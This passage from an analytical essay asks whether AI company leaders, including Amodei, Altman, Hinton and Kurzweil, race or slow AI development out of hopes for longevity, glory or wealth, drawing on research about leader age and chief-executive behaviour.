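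In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if humanity is six generations of AI away from losing control, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that loss by only 84 days. He objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to wait too. Like Anthropic's earlier conditions for pausing, this requirement suggests fear of rivals more than hopes for medical advances.

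Outsiders can't check the six-week delay either, because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to lead the industry by example. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, saying that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field.

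The two essays are therefore better evidence of what Amodei thinks companies should do than of what he would give up. At 43, he has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of dying during a six-week delay, so accepting one is almost no evidence of whether he would sacrifice years of life. But the essays count against the claim that anyone who expects AI to cure disease will oppose slowing down. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that Altman, who has put his own money into longevity research, also agreed that AI development needs pacing.

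### Hinton and Kurzweil

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, was born about ten weeks before Kurzweil. Kurzweil joined Google in late 2012, and Hinton joined a few months later. If having few years left made people want faster AI, both men should want it strongly.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

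Hinton has personal reasons to value medical progress, since two of his wives died of cancer. He expects AI to improve healthcare a great deal, but he doesn't seem to share Kurzweil's hope of using technology to live indefinitely. In August 2025 he said that living forever would be a big mistake, and asked his audience whether they wanted 200-year-old white men running the world.

Hinton is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that old people will want to hurry, but a weaker one to the claim that people who hope AI will save them will want to. He also no longer has a product to launch. Two people are too few to tell whether he and Kurzweil differ because of how much they want a very long life, how dangerous they think AI is, or both.

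### Studies of political leaders and chief executives

Larger studies avoid cherry-picking. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005), Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam examined more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002 and found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes, although the pattern depended on the type of government.

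A shorter time horizon could explain this result, since an old leader may want to settle a conflict while still in charge. But older leaders tend to have more experience and may have firmer control of their governments. And starting a dispute isn't much like launching AI, which might extend the leader's life.

Older chief executives are usually more cautious. Soojin Yim (2013) found that an American company whose chief executive was 20 years older than another's was about 30% less likely to announce an acquisition. Matthew Serfling (2014) found that older chief executives of listed American firms spent less on research and ran companies with less volatile share prices. These studies can't completely separate the effect of age from the way companies choose their leaders, because a firm with a steady business may prefer an older person.

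Leaders can also experiment less the longer they serve and as they approach retirement. Danny Miller and Jamal Shamsie (2001) found that the heads of the major Hollywood studios from the 1930s to the 1960s experimented less with new kinds of film the longer they stayed in the job. Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan (1991) found that chief executives in research-heavy industries tended to spend less on research in their last years in office, especially if they owned little stock. As with earnings targets, a short horizon seems to slow long projects.

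Yim explains her result by noting that acquisitions tend to bring a chief executive a large and permanent pay rise, which a younger one can collect for longer. Altman and Amodei could be bold for a similar reason, with decades ahead to enjoy having won. If so, their long personal horizons would encourage racing, which is the opposite of the idea that old leaders race because they have little time left and want to escape death.

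### Glory, wealth and being first

Häggström thinks Amodei's motives for racing are probably glory and ambition more than money. His main evidence is the end of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026), a January essay about AI's risks, where Amodei says that humanity can win and has no time to lose. Häggström reads this as the language of a man who sees himself as a superhero. But Amodei is praising the courage of humanity in general, and in 2024 he criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Neither passage is strong evidence of what he wants for himself.

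Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick (2007) tried to measure this kind of motive without asking executives to describe themselves. They studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Their measure of narcissism included the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report and how often the executive said "I" in interviews. Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, but did no better or worse on average. This suggests that a leader's vanity could make an AI company take larger risks, though no comparable study of today's AI developers seems to exist.

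A wish for glory needn't favour speed, since a leader could become famous for building superintelligence first or for negotiating the agreement that made it safe. After Amodei's September essay, Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman replied indirectly by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

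The evidence on wealth is also mixed. OpenAI's Greg Brockman wondered in a 2017 diary entry, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, what would get him to $1 billion. He was thinking about the company's structure and his own future there, so the entry is evidence that he was interested in money, but not that he wanted to develop AI faster. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave them extremely rich.

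Amodei's call for restraint hasn't obviously cost him money either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning news of the six-week delay came out, according to Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay.

### From motive to decision

Biographical evidence of a leader's motive is more convincing if the leader mentioned the motive in private, or spent their own money on it, than if they mentioned it while selling a product. Altman's $180 million investment in longevity research is good evidence that he wants people to live longer. Public promises to cure disease are weaker evidence, because they also attract customers, staff and political support.

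To show that the hope of living longer changed a leader's decision, we would need to know what the leader would have done without it. Most people who start AI companies expect great things from AI, so their shared hope for medical breakthroughs does little to explain why some want to go faster than others. Competition might also have forced the same decision on someone with no interest in living longer.

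Individual leaders can make a difference. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, and found that economic growth often changed afterwards, particularly in autocracies. Because the timing of these deaths was close to random, they could separate the leader's influence from other causes. Their method doesn't show which of a leader's motives affected growth.

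Documents from the time of a decision are usually more helpful for understanding why it was made. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He was 30 and writing privately to a potential partner. He gave competition with Google as the reason for starting and didn't mention living longer.
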